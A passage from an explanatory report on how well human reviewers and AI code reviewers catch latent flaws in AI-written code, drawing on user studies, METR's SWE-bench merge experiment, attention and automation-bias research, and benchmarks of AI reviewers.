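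The share of resolved defects rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three. Participants checked about as often in the later tasks but recognised more of the defects. By then they had seen their earlier results, and one said that failing a task made them suspect a trap in the others. The study cannot separate the effect of this feedback from the effect of practice.

A visible failure may also make people more careful for a short time. When a silent defect came immediately after a task with a visible one, participants resolved 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they resolved 1 of 11, but that figure comes from only six people, and the tasks varied in difficulty. Overall, the catch rate was close to 40% whether or not participants had already seen a visible failure in that round. The next section covers attention research that could explain a short-lived effect.

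The tasks were short, and some participants said they would have checked more carefully if the stakes had been higher. The study also reports no false alarm rate, so it is unclear how often people tried to fix code that was already right.

### Programmers who check assertions

Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, measured both kinds of error. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a function's result doesn't meet a given condition. Some researchers hope that people can review a few assertions instead of the whole program, but this works only if they can tell good assertions from bad ones.

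In the experiment, 86 Python programmers from a range of professions each judged ten assertions that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had written for short functions. Nobody had planted the errors. In one example, a function reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The assertion was meant to avoid comparing a number with itself, but it skipped every pair of equal numbers. If the list contains 5 twice, the function correctly reports a close pair, but the assertion wrongly raises an error.

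The programmers recognised 49% of the incorrect assertions (their catch rate) and mistook 26% of the correct ones for incorrect (their false alarm rate). They were about equally confident about both kinds of assertion. If 20% of a model's assertions were wrong, a review at these rates would leave about 15% of the approved ones wrong, lowering the error rate by only a quarter.

Plain English explanations did not help overall. Judgements were less accurate with poor explanations than with good ones, and poor explanations raised confidence to 4.25 out of 5, from 3.99 with no explanation. A reviewer who reads an agent's summary before its code could have the same problem. The models were old, the functions were simple, and the participants had never seen the code before.

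### Maintainers and code that passes its tests

People who maintain a project should be better judges of changes to it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes an experiment with four maintainers in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). They came from scikit-learn, Sphinx and Pytest, three of the 12 open-source Python projects in SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark has 500 real problems and an automated grader that runs tests on each solution.

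The reviewers assessed 296 pull requests by five AI models, covering 95 of the problems, and said whether they would merge each one or ask for changes. METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written each one. They worked on GitHub as usual, but without the project's automated checks, and METR asked them to overlook missing tests.

To measure how consistent such decisions are, METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%. METR therefore reports each model's result as a share of 68%, so a model with 34% of its solutions accepted scores 50%. With this adjustment, the models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than those from the automated grader, compared with 35 points without it. Roughly half of the pull requests that passed the tests would not have been merged.

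#### What the tests missed

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some pull requests passed the tests but failed to solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards. The 24-point gap includes both functional flaws and matters of style, so it is not a count of latent flaws.

The reasons changed as the models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more functional problems in solutions that had passed. This fits the selection effect. Between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, most of the improvement was in code quality.

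The tests rarely rejected valid work. METR had the maintainers review 31 failed patches covering 27 problems, and the grader had rejected a valid solution for only one problem. In this sample, a failure was much stronger evidence that a patch was flawed than a pass was that it was ready to merge.

The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, so the size of the gap for current agents is unknown. METR found weak signs that the gap was growing, but the result depended on which models it included. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually revise after a reviewer's comments.

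#### Why maintainers rejected merged code

Reviewers had already approved all 47 human patches, yet the maintainers rejected about a third of them. The projects' standards may have changed since the first review, and the maintainers lacked their normal tools. In some cases, the original reviewer may have missed a real flaw. The rest of the disagreement is noise, meaning that the decision depends on who reviews the code and when. Many of the objections were probably minor, because the maintainers rated the human patches, on average, as about 90% of the way to being ready.

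The 68% figure is uncertain because it comes from so few patches. The true acceptance rate could plausibly be from about 54% to 80%, which would put the gap between tests and maintainers at roughly 15 to 30 points. METR's margins of error do not include this uncertainty. Even if the gap is only 15 points, maintainers would reject many solutions that pass the tests.

### When experts disagree about a flaw

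This kind of noise also affects studies that use expert opinion as ground truth. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an experiment by Le and colleagues in which 35 professional developers judged 189 automatically generated bug fixes, with five developers for each fix. All five agreed on 118 of them, or 62%. A 9% error rate per developer would be enough to cause this much disagreement if the errors were independent, though they were probably concentrated in the harder cases.

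Reviewers can agree completely about whether code is correct and still be wrong. The developers did not maintain the projects, so they had to guess at unwritten requirements. Automatically generated tests later showed that several fixes earlier researchers had labelled correct were wrong.

People also disagree about how serious a reviewer's comment is. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), experts labelled each review comment as a bug, a valid suggestion or noise. Agreement between pairs of experts ranged from 0.48 to 0.75. If one of these experts decided which comments counted as real bugs, a reviewer's catch rate would depend partly on the choice of expert.

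### Professionals tested on known errors

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) presents five datasets of correct and flawed solutions in which experts marked the errors. The datasets cover medicine, law, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an artificial language with strict grammar. Professionals also judged the solutions in some of the datasets, which gives a rough catch rate for those fields.

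| Material | Reviewer | Flawed items caught | Sound items rejected | Named the right error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical exam questions | One clinician | 44% | 8% | 34% |
| Sentences in legal arguments | One lawyer | 82% | 4% | 59% |
| Sentences in arguments about surgery | Majority of three clinicians | 90% | 9% | 85% |
| Sentences in arguments about Lojban grammar | One expert | 87% | 1% | 87% |
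| Short competition programs | Programmers | 98% | 1% | – |

The last column matters because a reviewer can reject flawed work for the wrong reason, and an author who corrected the wrong problem would leave the real one in place. The lawyer flagged 82% of the flawed sentences but gave the same objection as the other experts for only 59%. These figures are approximate because they depend on a language model to identify when two descriptions referred to the same error.

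The medical figure was low even though clinicians could search the internet and reported spending a median of 29 minutes per question. Recchia and colleagues had deliberately chosen questions that were hard for GPT-4, which had answered 80% of the original set incorrectly. The errors were the model's own, and each came with a long argument supporting it. Some misses may also reflect real differences in medical practice, because most of the clinicians worked in Britain and the exam was American. For the later questions, the researchers warned the clinicians that the model was usually wrong. The doctor who answered every question then agreed with the answer key more often, but the group of doctors who shared the second set of reviews did not.

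The programmers did far better, although GPT-4 had missed every bug in the programs they reviewed. Competition problems come with a complete specification, and the programs are short. The programmers also had to support each rejection with an input on which the program failed, and each acceptance with four inputs that it handled correctly. This pushed them towards the specific tests that most participants in *Looks Fine to Me* did not run when they missed a defect.

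The two programming results, 98% and 39%, are therefore compatible. Their average would not be a useful estimate for ordinary code review, where the specification is often incomplete and nobody requires a failing test. Doctors in the experiment with patient messages, which was run under different conditions again, caught about a third of the planted errors. A catch rate depends on the flaw, the reviewer and the procedure, so a company that wants to know its reviewers' rate has to measure it on work like its own.

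In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, researchers tested nine automatic methods for judging bug fixes on a new collection of 1,988 fixes, of which 83 were correct. Methods that had learned from earlier examples, or that compared the new code with the old, became less accurate. Human reviewers may adapt better, but a catch rate measured on small, familiar changes could also fail to hold when agents start submitting large ones.

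### Experts these experiments leave out

None of the experiments described here measured how many latent flaws senior engineers miss in systems they have maintained for years. METR's maintainers knew their projects well, but nobody had an independent list of the flaws in the code they reviewed. Dissanayake and colleagues planted known defects, but few of their participants were advanced programmers, and all of them worked on small, unfamiliar tasks.

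These studies also do not include security researchers looking for vulnerabilities in working code, performance engineers looking for code that will fail under load, or mathematicians checking a long AI-written proof. Recchia and colleagues recruited 20 scientists, most of them with doctorates, to check and rewrite flawed solutions to hard science questions, but did not test how well other scientists could find the errors. They used an AI model as a stand-in, giving it both the correct and the flawed solution and asking it to locate the first mistake.

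To test senior engineers, researchers could return a project to its state just before someone introduced a flaw and ask experienced maintainers to review the change again. The researchers would have to avoid bugs that the maintainers remember, which is hardest with the people who know the project best. They would also need a lot of expert time. For comparison, having two clinicians review each of the 319 medical questions in *FindTheFlaws* would take about 300 hours in total, at a typical 29 minutes per question.

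## Why do skilled reviewers stop looking closely?

Radiologists, airport screeners and pilots sometimes miss things they have trained for years to notice. Psychologists have found that people miss more when the target is rare, when they have been on watch for a long time, and when a machine that is usually right does part of the checking. People who review AI-generated code often deal with both rare flaws and reliable tools. They also have more code to read than before, so some reviewers who seem careless are short of time.

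### Rare targets

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search simulated X-ray images of luggage for target objects. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe the usual explanation, which comes from signal detection theory. The theory separates a searcher's sensitivity, *d*′, from their criterion, *c*. Sensitivity is how well the searcher can tell targets from everything else, and the criterion is how much evidence they want before they say "yes". In the simplest version,

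catch rate = Φ(*d*′/2 − *c*) and false alarm rate = Φ(−*d*′/2 − *c*)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. For a searcher with a sensitivity of 2, the results are:

| Criterion | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (neutral) | 84% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 7% |
| 1 | 50% | 2% |

The searcher in the last row is as skilled as the one in the first but requires stronger evidence. Studies have repeatedly found that rarity mainly changes the criterion and has little effect on sensitivity.

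People also stop searching sooner when targets are rare. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* explains that they inspect less of the picture before they answer "no", and often never look at the target they miss. In radiology, more than a third of missed cancers are in areas where the radiologist's gaze never settled. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people searching X-rayed baggage also look at fewer objects as targets become rarer.

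Expertise offers little protection against the effect. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show it too, and drivers notice fewer road hazards when hazards are rare, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Wolfe's team tried seven remedies, including slowing people down and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the only one that worked was inserting short bursts of common targets and telling people after each answer whether they were right. This also increased false alarms.

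The success of those bursts suggests that people adjust to how common they believe targets are. This could explain why programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* seemed to catch more silent defects right after a task with a visible one. The visible defect may have worked like a very short burst of common targets.

Feedback can also make the effect worse. Caruso and colleagues describe several experiments in which people became reluctant to say "yes" only when they learned after each answer whether it was right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Novices and experts who searched for blast cells, a type of immature blood cell, did not change their threshold for saying "yes" much when they received no feedback.

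Code reviewers get misleading feedback because a change with a latent flaw can look like a success for weeks or months. A reviewer who learns from experience will therefore probably underestimate how common latent flaws are.

### Long watches and reliable machines

The classic experiment on vigilance is Norman Mackworth's from 1948. He wanted to know why radar operators missed signals late in a shift. For two hours, participants watched a pointer move in small steps around a blank dial and reported the occasional double step. They missed roughly 15% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that.

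This result carries over poorly to reading code. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* emphasises that the signal in such experiments vanishes within moments, while a medical image stays on the screen until the expert moves on. A diff stays on the screen too, so a reviewer whose mind wanders can go back. Mackworth's task is more like supervising an agent live, where a person watches a stream of commands and has to stop a harmful one before it runs.

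In *Performance consequences of automation-induced "complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh gave people a simple flight simulation. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. They had to step in when it missed one. They detected about a third of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about 80% when it kept switching between high and low. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, they caught nearly all of them, so complacency appeared only when they had other tasks to attend to.

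*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) measured automation bias directly in students doing another simulated flight task. Some students had only gauges, while others had the same gauges plus a computer that announced important events. When the computer failed to announce an event, the students who had it missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for those with only gauges. When the computer gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the gauges contradicted it.

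Like that computer, a test suite reports only the problems it detects, and a reviewer may take a lack of reported problems as evidence that nothing is wrong. An AI reviewer's comments can have the same effect as the wrong instructions if they draw attention to the wrong place.

### From X-rays to code

A reviewer may not recognise a latent flaw however long they look at it, unlike a weapon in a suitcase. To find the flaw in the refund function, a reviewer has to wonder what happens to customers who cancel, and then has to open a file outside the diff. In *Looks Fine to Me*, some participants did not recognise the defect even when output on their screens exposed it. Code reviewers can therefore fail in an additional way that studies of visual search do not measure.

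The laboratory tasks are also unusually repetitive. A searcher may answer hundreds of times in an hour, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that some misses come from a motor habit of pressing the "absent" key. A developer who reviews a few substantial changes a day is unlikely to develop such a habit, though one who clicks "approve" on dozens of small ones might.

The tendency to stop early probably carries over to code review, since it depends on what people expect to find. A code reviewer would stop before opening the second file or running one more input. But none of these experiments on attention used code, and none of the programming experiments in the previous section varied how often the work was flawed, so the size of the effect in code review is unknown.

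If the effect does apply, those experiments overestimate the share of flaws that reviewers catch in practice. Two-thirds of the tasks in *Looks Fine to Me* contained a defect, so a reviewer who meets one latent flaw in every hundred changes would probably catch a smaller share than the participants did.

### What a label changes

Many developers say they distrust AI-written code. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) used an eye tracker to test whether developers read code more closely when they are told that AI wrote it. Thirty-two practitioners from 20 organisations reviewed four short Python files as pull requests. The code came from versions of two open-source projects that predate ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, so people had written all of it. The researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool, and each passage had the label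 for only some participants.

Participants looked at the labelled passages for longer. They spent about five seconds more on a six-line passage that usually took 15 seconds, and 15 seconds more on a 25-line passage, a rise of 60%. But their eyes still moved across the code in jumps of about the same length. Short jumps usually indicate detailed reading, so participants were not reading the labelled code in more detail, though many believed they had been more thorough.

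Participants may have spent part of the extra time comparing the code with the prompt that had supposedly produced it. The label included this prompt, and 14 participants said they used it in their review, whereas the unlabelled version had no prompt. The researchers planted faults in the files but did not measure how many of these faults participants found, so it is unclear whether the extra seconds improved the reviews.

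Twenty participants said the label made no difference to their approach. Among the other 12, those who trusted AI more tended to check style and consistency, while those who trusted it less checked the logic. In an earlier experiment by Bertram and colleagues, cited by Khojah and colleagues, reviewers who believed a patch came from a machine shifted their gaze from the code to the tests, which are the wrong place to look for a latent flaw.

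#### Told that a person wrote the other patch

*Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026) examined choices instead of eye movements. The researchers recruited 111 master's students and 14 professionals and analysed the answers of 93 people, after excluding those who withheld consent or failed most of the attention checks. For each of four real vulnerabilities in Java projects, participants chose the better of two patches. AI models had written both patches, but the researchers then told participants that a person had written one and an AI model the other, and let them change their minds.

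| What participants learned about their chosen patch | Students who switched | Professionals who switched | All who switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A person wrote it" | 10 of 158 (6.3%) | 2 of 28 (7.1%) | 12 of 186 (6.5%) |
| "AI wrote it" | 30 of 158 (19.0%) | 2 of 28 (7.1%) | 32 of 186 (17.2%) |

The label made students about three times as likely to abandon a patch they had just preferred. Professionals showed no such difference, but there were very few of them. Their two switches out of 28 are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 24%, which includes the students' 19%.

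The researchers had checked that every patch fixed its vulnerability and preserved the program's behaviour, so switching did not help anyone avoid a flaw. Participants switched because of who they thought had written the patch. Some admitted this, although nearly three-quarters of the written explanations did not mention the author.

More worryingly, students mentioned security in 49% of the explanations for their first choice, while professionals mentioned it in only 27% of theirs and more often cited good coding practice. Iannone and colleagues suggest that the professionals took correctness for granted because they knew both patches had passed the relevant tests. If so, the more experienced group relied more on the tests, which latent flaws get past. Their explanation is a guess based on 14 people, and the professionals may have checked security without writing about it.

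#### Distrust of AI, acceptance of its work

These results are compatible with the evidence that people accept AI output too readily, as the surgeons in *Editing with AI* did when they sent most of the drafts unchanged. The label affects a reader's opinion of the author, but the decision to approve depends mostly on how the work itself looks. Even in the patch experiment, participants kept the supposedly AI-written patch 83% of the time.

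Readable code, helpful comments and neat error handling all made participants more likely to choose a patch. Current models are good at producing all three, and a program can have them and still contain a latent flaw. A label gives the reader a general reason to be suspicious but doesn't identify a specific error to look for. Most of the programmers who missed silent defects had checked the code without a specific error in mind.

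Labels also become less useful as AI writes more of the code. At the company described next, about 90% of pull requests carried an AI label by the spring of 2026, so a reviewer who wanted to give labelled work extra attention would have had to give it to nearly every pull request.

### When output doubles

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month.

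The total number of pull requests rose even more, to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, because more people were contributing. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the amount of code per reviewer probably more than doubled.

The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a person wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84% and overtook human review within months of the announcement. Combining these shares with the growth in volume gives a rough picture of where the extra work went:

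| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more pull requests than before. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month and roughly doubled the number they approved without comment. But the number of changes that no person had reviewed grew about ninefold.

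These figures do not prove that reviewers became complacent, because a reviewer may read code carefully and approve it without comment. He and colleagues also did not find that reviewers were more lenient towards AI-written code. They compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those with the AI label were just as likely to get a human review, received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first review to the merge. Reviewers scrutinised code less across the whole company, which suggests a shortage of time more than misplaced trust in AI. The cockpit experiments suggest that time pressure and misplaced trust are connected, because people relied too much on the automatic system only when they had other work to do.

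#### What happened to quality

The obvious measures of quality barely changed. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-labelled change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. The researchers interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and it is good evidence that the company did not start merging many changes that broke things immediately.

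The study is much weaker evidence about latent flaws. Engineers undo a change only after they notice that something is wrong, and two weeks is a short time to notice. The Pytest flaw took 23 days to surface, so the two-week window would have missed it. The comparison with new features could also hide a rise in bug fixes if both grew together. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures do not cover incidents, undetected defects or maintainability. They also studied only one company, which had chosen to invest heavily in AI.

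### How much review agents' pull requests receive

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in open-source projects with at least 100 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark). Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review, 22.7% were reviewed only by AI systems, and 15.9% were reviewed with a person taking part.

Much of the difference that makes human oversight look rare in these figures comes from the choice of projects. In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, a person took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' work and 30.8% of the human work. The form of the review differed more. Among reviewed pull requests, people alone reviewed 8% of the agents' and 25% of the human ones. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix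 a failed check, compared with under 2% of those on human work.

Duma and colleagues could not detect people who read the code without leaving a trace, and they counted a pull request without comments as unreviewed even if someone had approved it. By that rule, about half of the pull requests at He and colleagues' company would count as having no human review even though a person had approved them. A comment that only says "looks good to me" counts as human review, whether or not its author read the code.

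In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) report that more than half of agents' merged pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 the share had fallen towards 14%, which is normal for human work. Open-source projects therefore seem to have become more careful with agents' code over the same months that the company became less careful. One possible reason is that volunteers can leave a pull request waiting, while the company's engineers had a target to meet.

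Even this improvement depends on who counts as a reviewer. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the developer who assigned the agent the work was the only person to examine 40.1% of agents' pull requests, and the corresponding figure for human work was 21.5%. Agents' code gets more independent review than human code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if they count as the author. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a study by Yu and colleagues that found the opposite trend within individuals, who approved more of the agents' work and commented less over time. Both findings could be true, because the average project can become stricter while its regular reviewers grow used to agents.

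### When a quick look is enough

Reading less closely can also be a sensible response to better code. In the luggage experiment, people missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures had one and 30% when 1% did, but the number of missed targets fell from about 35 to about three per 1,000 pictures. Someone who kept spending as long on each picture would have used a great deal of time to find two or three more targets.

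Reviewers describe their own behaviour similarly. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 people with experience of code review. Respondents did not reject AI-written pull requests as a class, but said they put more effort into those with a limited scope, a clear reason for the change, evidence beyond the automated checks, and a person who would answer questions and take responsibility afterwards. These are stated preferences, but they suggest that reviewers ration their attention deliberately.

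A simple calculation shows when a review is worth its cost. Let *p* be the chance that a change is flawed, *r* the reviewer's catch rate, *L* the extra loss if the flaw escapes, and *C* the cost of the review. Ignoring false alarms and the other benefits of review, such as learning the code, the review pays for itself if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

Suppose a review takes half an hour at $100 an hour, 2% of changes are flawed, and the reviewer catches 40% of the flaws. The review is worthwhile only if an escaped flaw costs more than $6,250 on average. A misaligned button costs far less than that, and the team can correct it in minutes, so it makes sense to skim such a change or skip the review. If the reviewer catches only 10% of the flaws, the threshold rises to $25,000. Requiring more reviews of the same kind would then waste money, and the team would do better to find a method that catches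 a larger share of the flaws.

The same reasoning applies to the searcher's criterion. In signal detection theory, the best policy is to say "yes" when the evidence favours a target by more than

((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

When targets make up 1% of cases, the first factor, the ratio of non-targets to targets, is 99, so it is rational to want much stronger evidence than when targets make up half. But if a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the two factors cancel out and the searcher should favor neither answer. A reviewer who demands stronger evidence because flaws are rare, without considering the harm of a miss, is applying only one of the two factors.

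Latent flaws also make the inputs unreliable. Reviewers estimate *p* from the flaws that have been found, so the estimate is too low when many remain undiscovered. They estimate *L* from flaws that someone noticed quickly and reversed easily, unlike the months-old update behind Microsoft's November outage. If the subscription company discovers that any customer can read any invoice, it can fix the flaw in minutes, but it cannot recover the invoices that other customers have already downloaded.

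## Can AI reviewers find what people miss?

An AI reviewer can read every change without getting tired. In a large test from October 2026, the best one found 64% of a set of bugs that had already passed human review. But AI reviewers also approve many wrong patches, and people who start from an AI review do not necessarily find more than they would alone.

### How an AI reviewer works

An AI reviewer usually starts with the diff and the description of the change, then opens the affected files and searches the rest of the repository for related code. For the refund function, it could search for every line that changes a customer's plan, which would lead it to the cancellation code that sets the price to zero. It could also write a short script that cancels an account, requests a refund and prints the result. Finally, it lists its findings, starting with the most serious.

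Agents seldom run code during reviews. Yang and colleagues recorded what ten models did while reviewing and found that 75% of their steps were reading and searching, and only 8% were running code. When an agent does run code, it can find bugs that others miss. In a review of yt-dlp, a program for downloading videos, Claude Opus 5 fetched about 25 archived web pages, ran the program on them, and reported that the program found what it needed on only two of the nine livestream pages tested.

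### Bugs traced back to their source

Yang and colleagues' benchmark, CRBugBench, consists of the confirmed bugs mentioned earlier. Reviewers pointed out some of them before the merge, and others surfaced later. To trace a later bug to its source, the researchers found the pull request that had last edited the lines the fix changed. Because that pull request might only have tidied the code, they used a language model to check whether it had introduced the bug. They examined 40 of the resulting bugs by hand and judged 37 to be real defects that a reviewer could have detected.

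The public part of the benchmark has 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source projects, split evenly between the two kinds of bug. The agent sees the project as it was at the time, with all later history deleted, and nobody tells it there is a bug to find. Three language models then decide by majority vote whether any of its findings describes the known bug.

| Model | Findings counted | Bugs found before the merge | Bugs found after the merge | Average |
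|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | First five | 59.1% | 36.4% | 47.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | First five | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | First only | 45.4% | 27.0% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | First only | 48.3% | 36.2% | 42.3% |

Opus 5 is five months newer than Opus 4.6. Its catch rate is 24 percentage points higher when five findings are counted, but only 6 points higher when only the first finding is counted. Much of the improvement therefore comes from longer reviews, since Opus 5 reports about six findings per review and Opus 4.6 about two. One of the six may be the known bug. The others could be real flaws or false alarms, and the benchmark does not count either. A review by Opus 5 costs about $3 and takes ten minutes, but a developer still has to go through the findings.

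The best agent found 64.2% of the bugs that human reviewers had missed. This is the best available evidence on whether AI finds what people miss, because these bugs were still in the code when people merged it. Yang and colleagues also report that people alone catch 50% of the bugs, and that people and the best agent together catch 82.1%. Half of the tasks come from bugs that reviewers caught and half from bugs they missed, so the human score had to be 50% and doesn't measure human skill. The combined figure is the half that reviewers caught plus 64.2% of the half they missed.

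Like any collection of past bugs, CRBugBench lacks the flaws that nobody has found yet, and agents may catch a smaller share of those.

#### Where agents do worse

Yang and colleagues added 800 tasks from two very large private repositories at one company, and models performed up to 25.5% worse on them than on the open-source tasks. Only 23% of the bugs in the private code were visible in the diff, compared with 46% in the open-source projects, and this difference explains about a fifth of the drop. Memorization may explain some of the rest, because the models could have seen the open-source projects during training but not the private code.

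Agents were also less likely to find a bug in a large change, in one that mixed several file types, or in a bug-fix pull request. They did worse on usability problems and on less severe bugs. Finding a latent flaw often requires other files, knowledge of the project or a test run. The odds of detection were 2.6 times as high for a bug visible in the diff as for one that required any of these.

Agents usually opened the faulty file even when they missed the bug. They opened it in 95.6% of reviews and commented on it in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%.

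Some agents trusted what the author had written. In a change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, a condition did not work as described in a code comment and the pull request's description, but every model approved it. In a change to the search engine Elasticsearch, Opus 5 took the faulty line as correct and checked the rest of the file against it.

### Patches that pass their tests but are wrong

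Some teams let an AI reviewer approve or reject a change, rather than list findings for a person to decide on. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested this in November 2026 with 90 patches that coding agents had written for Django. All 90 had passed the original tests, but stronger tests and a check of the labels showed that 55 were wrong and 35 correct. Three Claude models reviewed every patch at three effort settings, and could run code and write their own tests.

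| Model | Wrong patches accepted (low / medium / high effort) | Correct patches rejected (low / medium / high effort) | Cost per review at high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% / 47% / 45% | 6% / 6% / 6% | $0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% / 60% / 49% | 6% / 9% / 9% | $0.05 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% / 64% / 51% | 6% / 20% / 11% | $0.01 |

More effort helped all three models, although the improvement for Sonnet was not statistically significant. Opus made nearly all of its gain by the medium setting. Even at high effort, each model accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches. If one patch in six is wrong before review, the share of correct patches rises from 83% to 91% among those Opus approves at high effort. That roughly halves the share of wrong patches, which is useful but not enough for a change that could do serious harm.

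The models may be somewhat better than these figures suggest. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original problem report may not have required the behaviour that the stronger test checked, so accepting the patch was arguably reasonable. When the report clearly required the behaviour, Opus at high effort accepted only one of six wrong patches. But six cases are very few, and Opus 5.5 itself judged whether each report required the behaviour.

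The comments were more informative than the verdicts. Opus at high effort described the tested defect in 22 of the 30 wrong patches it rejected and 14 of the 25 it approved, or 36 of 55 overall (65%). A developer who merged every approved patch without reading the comments would have missed the descriptions of those 14 defects.

Remembering the official fix seemed to make reviews worse. Given only the problem reports, Opus could reproduce two-thirds of the lines in Django's official fixes, excluding lines already in the reports. At medium effort, it accepted 64% of the wrong patches when it remembered the whole fix and 27% when it remembered only part. Shen and colleagues suggest that a model may accept a patch because the patch resembles the fix it remembers. Problems whose fixes are well remembered could also be harder to review for other reasons.

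Both higher effort and a different prompt can help a model catch more flaws. In CRBugBench, raising the effort of the small model GPT-5.6 Luna from low to maximum increased its catch rate from about 36% to 57%, but the reviews cost 23 times as much. A prompt that asked for a comprehensive review raised GPT-5.6 Sol's catch rate by 5.3 percentage points at a similar cost. The same prompt barely changed the results for Opus 5, which already wrote long reviews.

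### Does a second model help?

Two reviewers who each catch half of the flaws will together catch three-quarters of them if their errors are independent. AI reviewers usually catch fewer than this because they tend to miss the same flaws. In Shen and colleagues' data, Opus at medium effort rejected 29 of the 55 wrong patches and Haiku at high effort rejected 27, but 22 of these were the same patches. Together they rejected 34, compared with the roughly 42 expected if their errors had been independent.

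| | Wrong patches turned away |
|---|---|
| Opus alone | 29 (53%) |
| Haiku alone | 27 (49%) |
| Both models, if their errors were independent | 42 (76%) |
| Both models, actual result | 34 (62%) |

The second model found five wrong patches that the first had missed, but it would have found about 13 if their errors had been independent. The overlap would also lead a team to underestimate the total number of wrong patches from the two lists. The formula for two reviewers gives 29 × 27 / 22, or about 36, but there were 55.

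Running the same model again may add even less. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude reviewed a function that used the wrong method to interpolate between values. In all five runs, Claude instead questioned whether the input was sorted and declared the implementation correct. The experiment had only five functions with one planted bug in each, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how common it is. In Shen and colleagues' study, Opus reviewed 20 patches a second time and changed none of its verdicts.

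Models from different companies may share fewer errors. In *LLM Code Reviews*, 87 of the 154 confirmed code defects were each found by only one model. Adding a second model from another company raised the share of defects found from 33.6% to 57.1%, and further models added less.

Yang and colleagues found a much smaller benefit. They had an agent combine three reviews into one and counted the first five findings. Compared with a single review, three reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol caught 2.4 percentage points more of the bugs found before the code was merged and 4.6 points more of those found afterwards. The gains were only 1.2 and 3.8 points when different models wrote the three reviews. Both approaches cost more than three times as much as a single review.

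The merging step may explain part of the disagreement. The combined reviews averaged only three or four findings, hardly more than a single review by GPT-5.6 Sol, so the merging agent probably discarded some correct findings that only one model had made. A team that keeps every finding from both models will lose fewer of these but have more false alarms to check.

### AI reviewers of papers

Scientific papers rarely come with tests, so a study of AI reviewers needs experts to judge the reviews. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) recruited 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' original reviewers and the rest from three AI models released in late 2025. The models could read the supplementary files and any submitted code.

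| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
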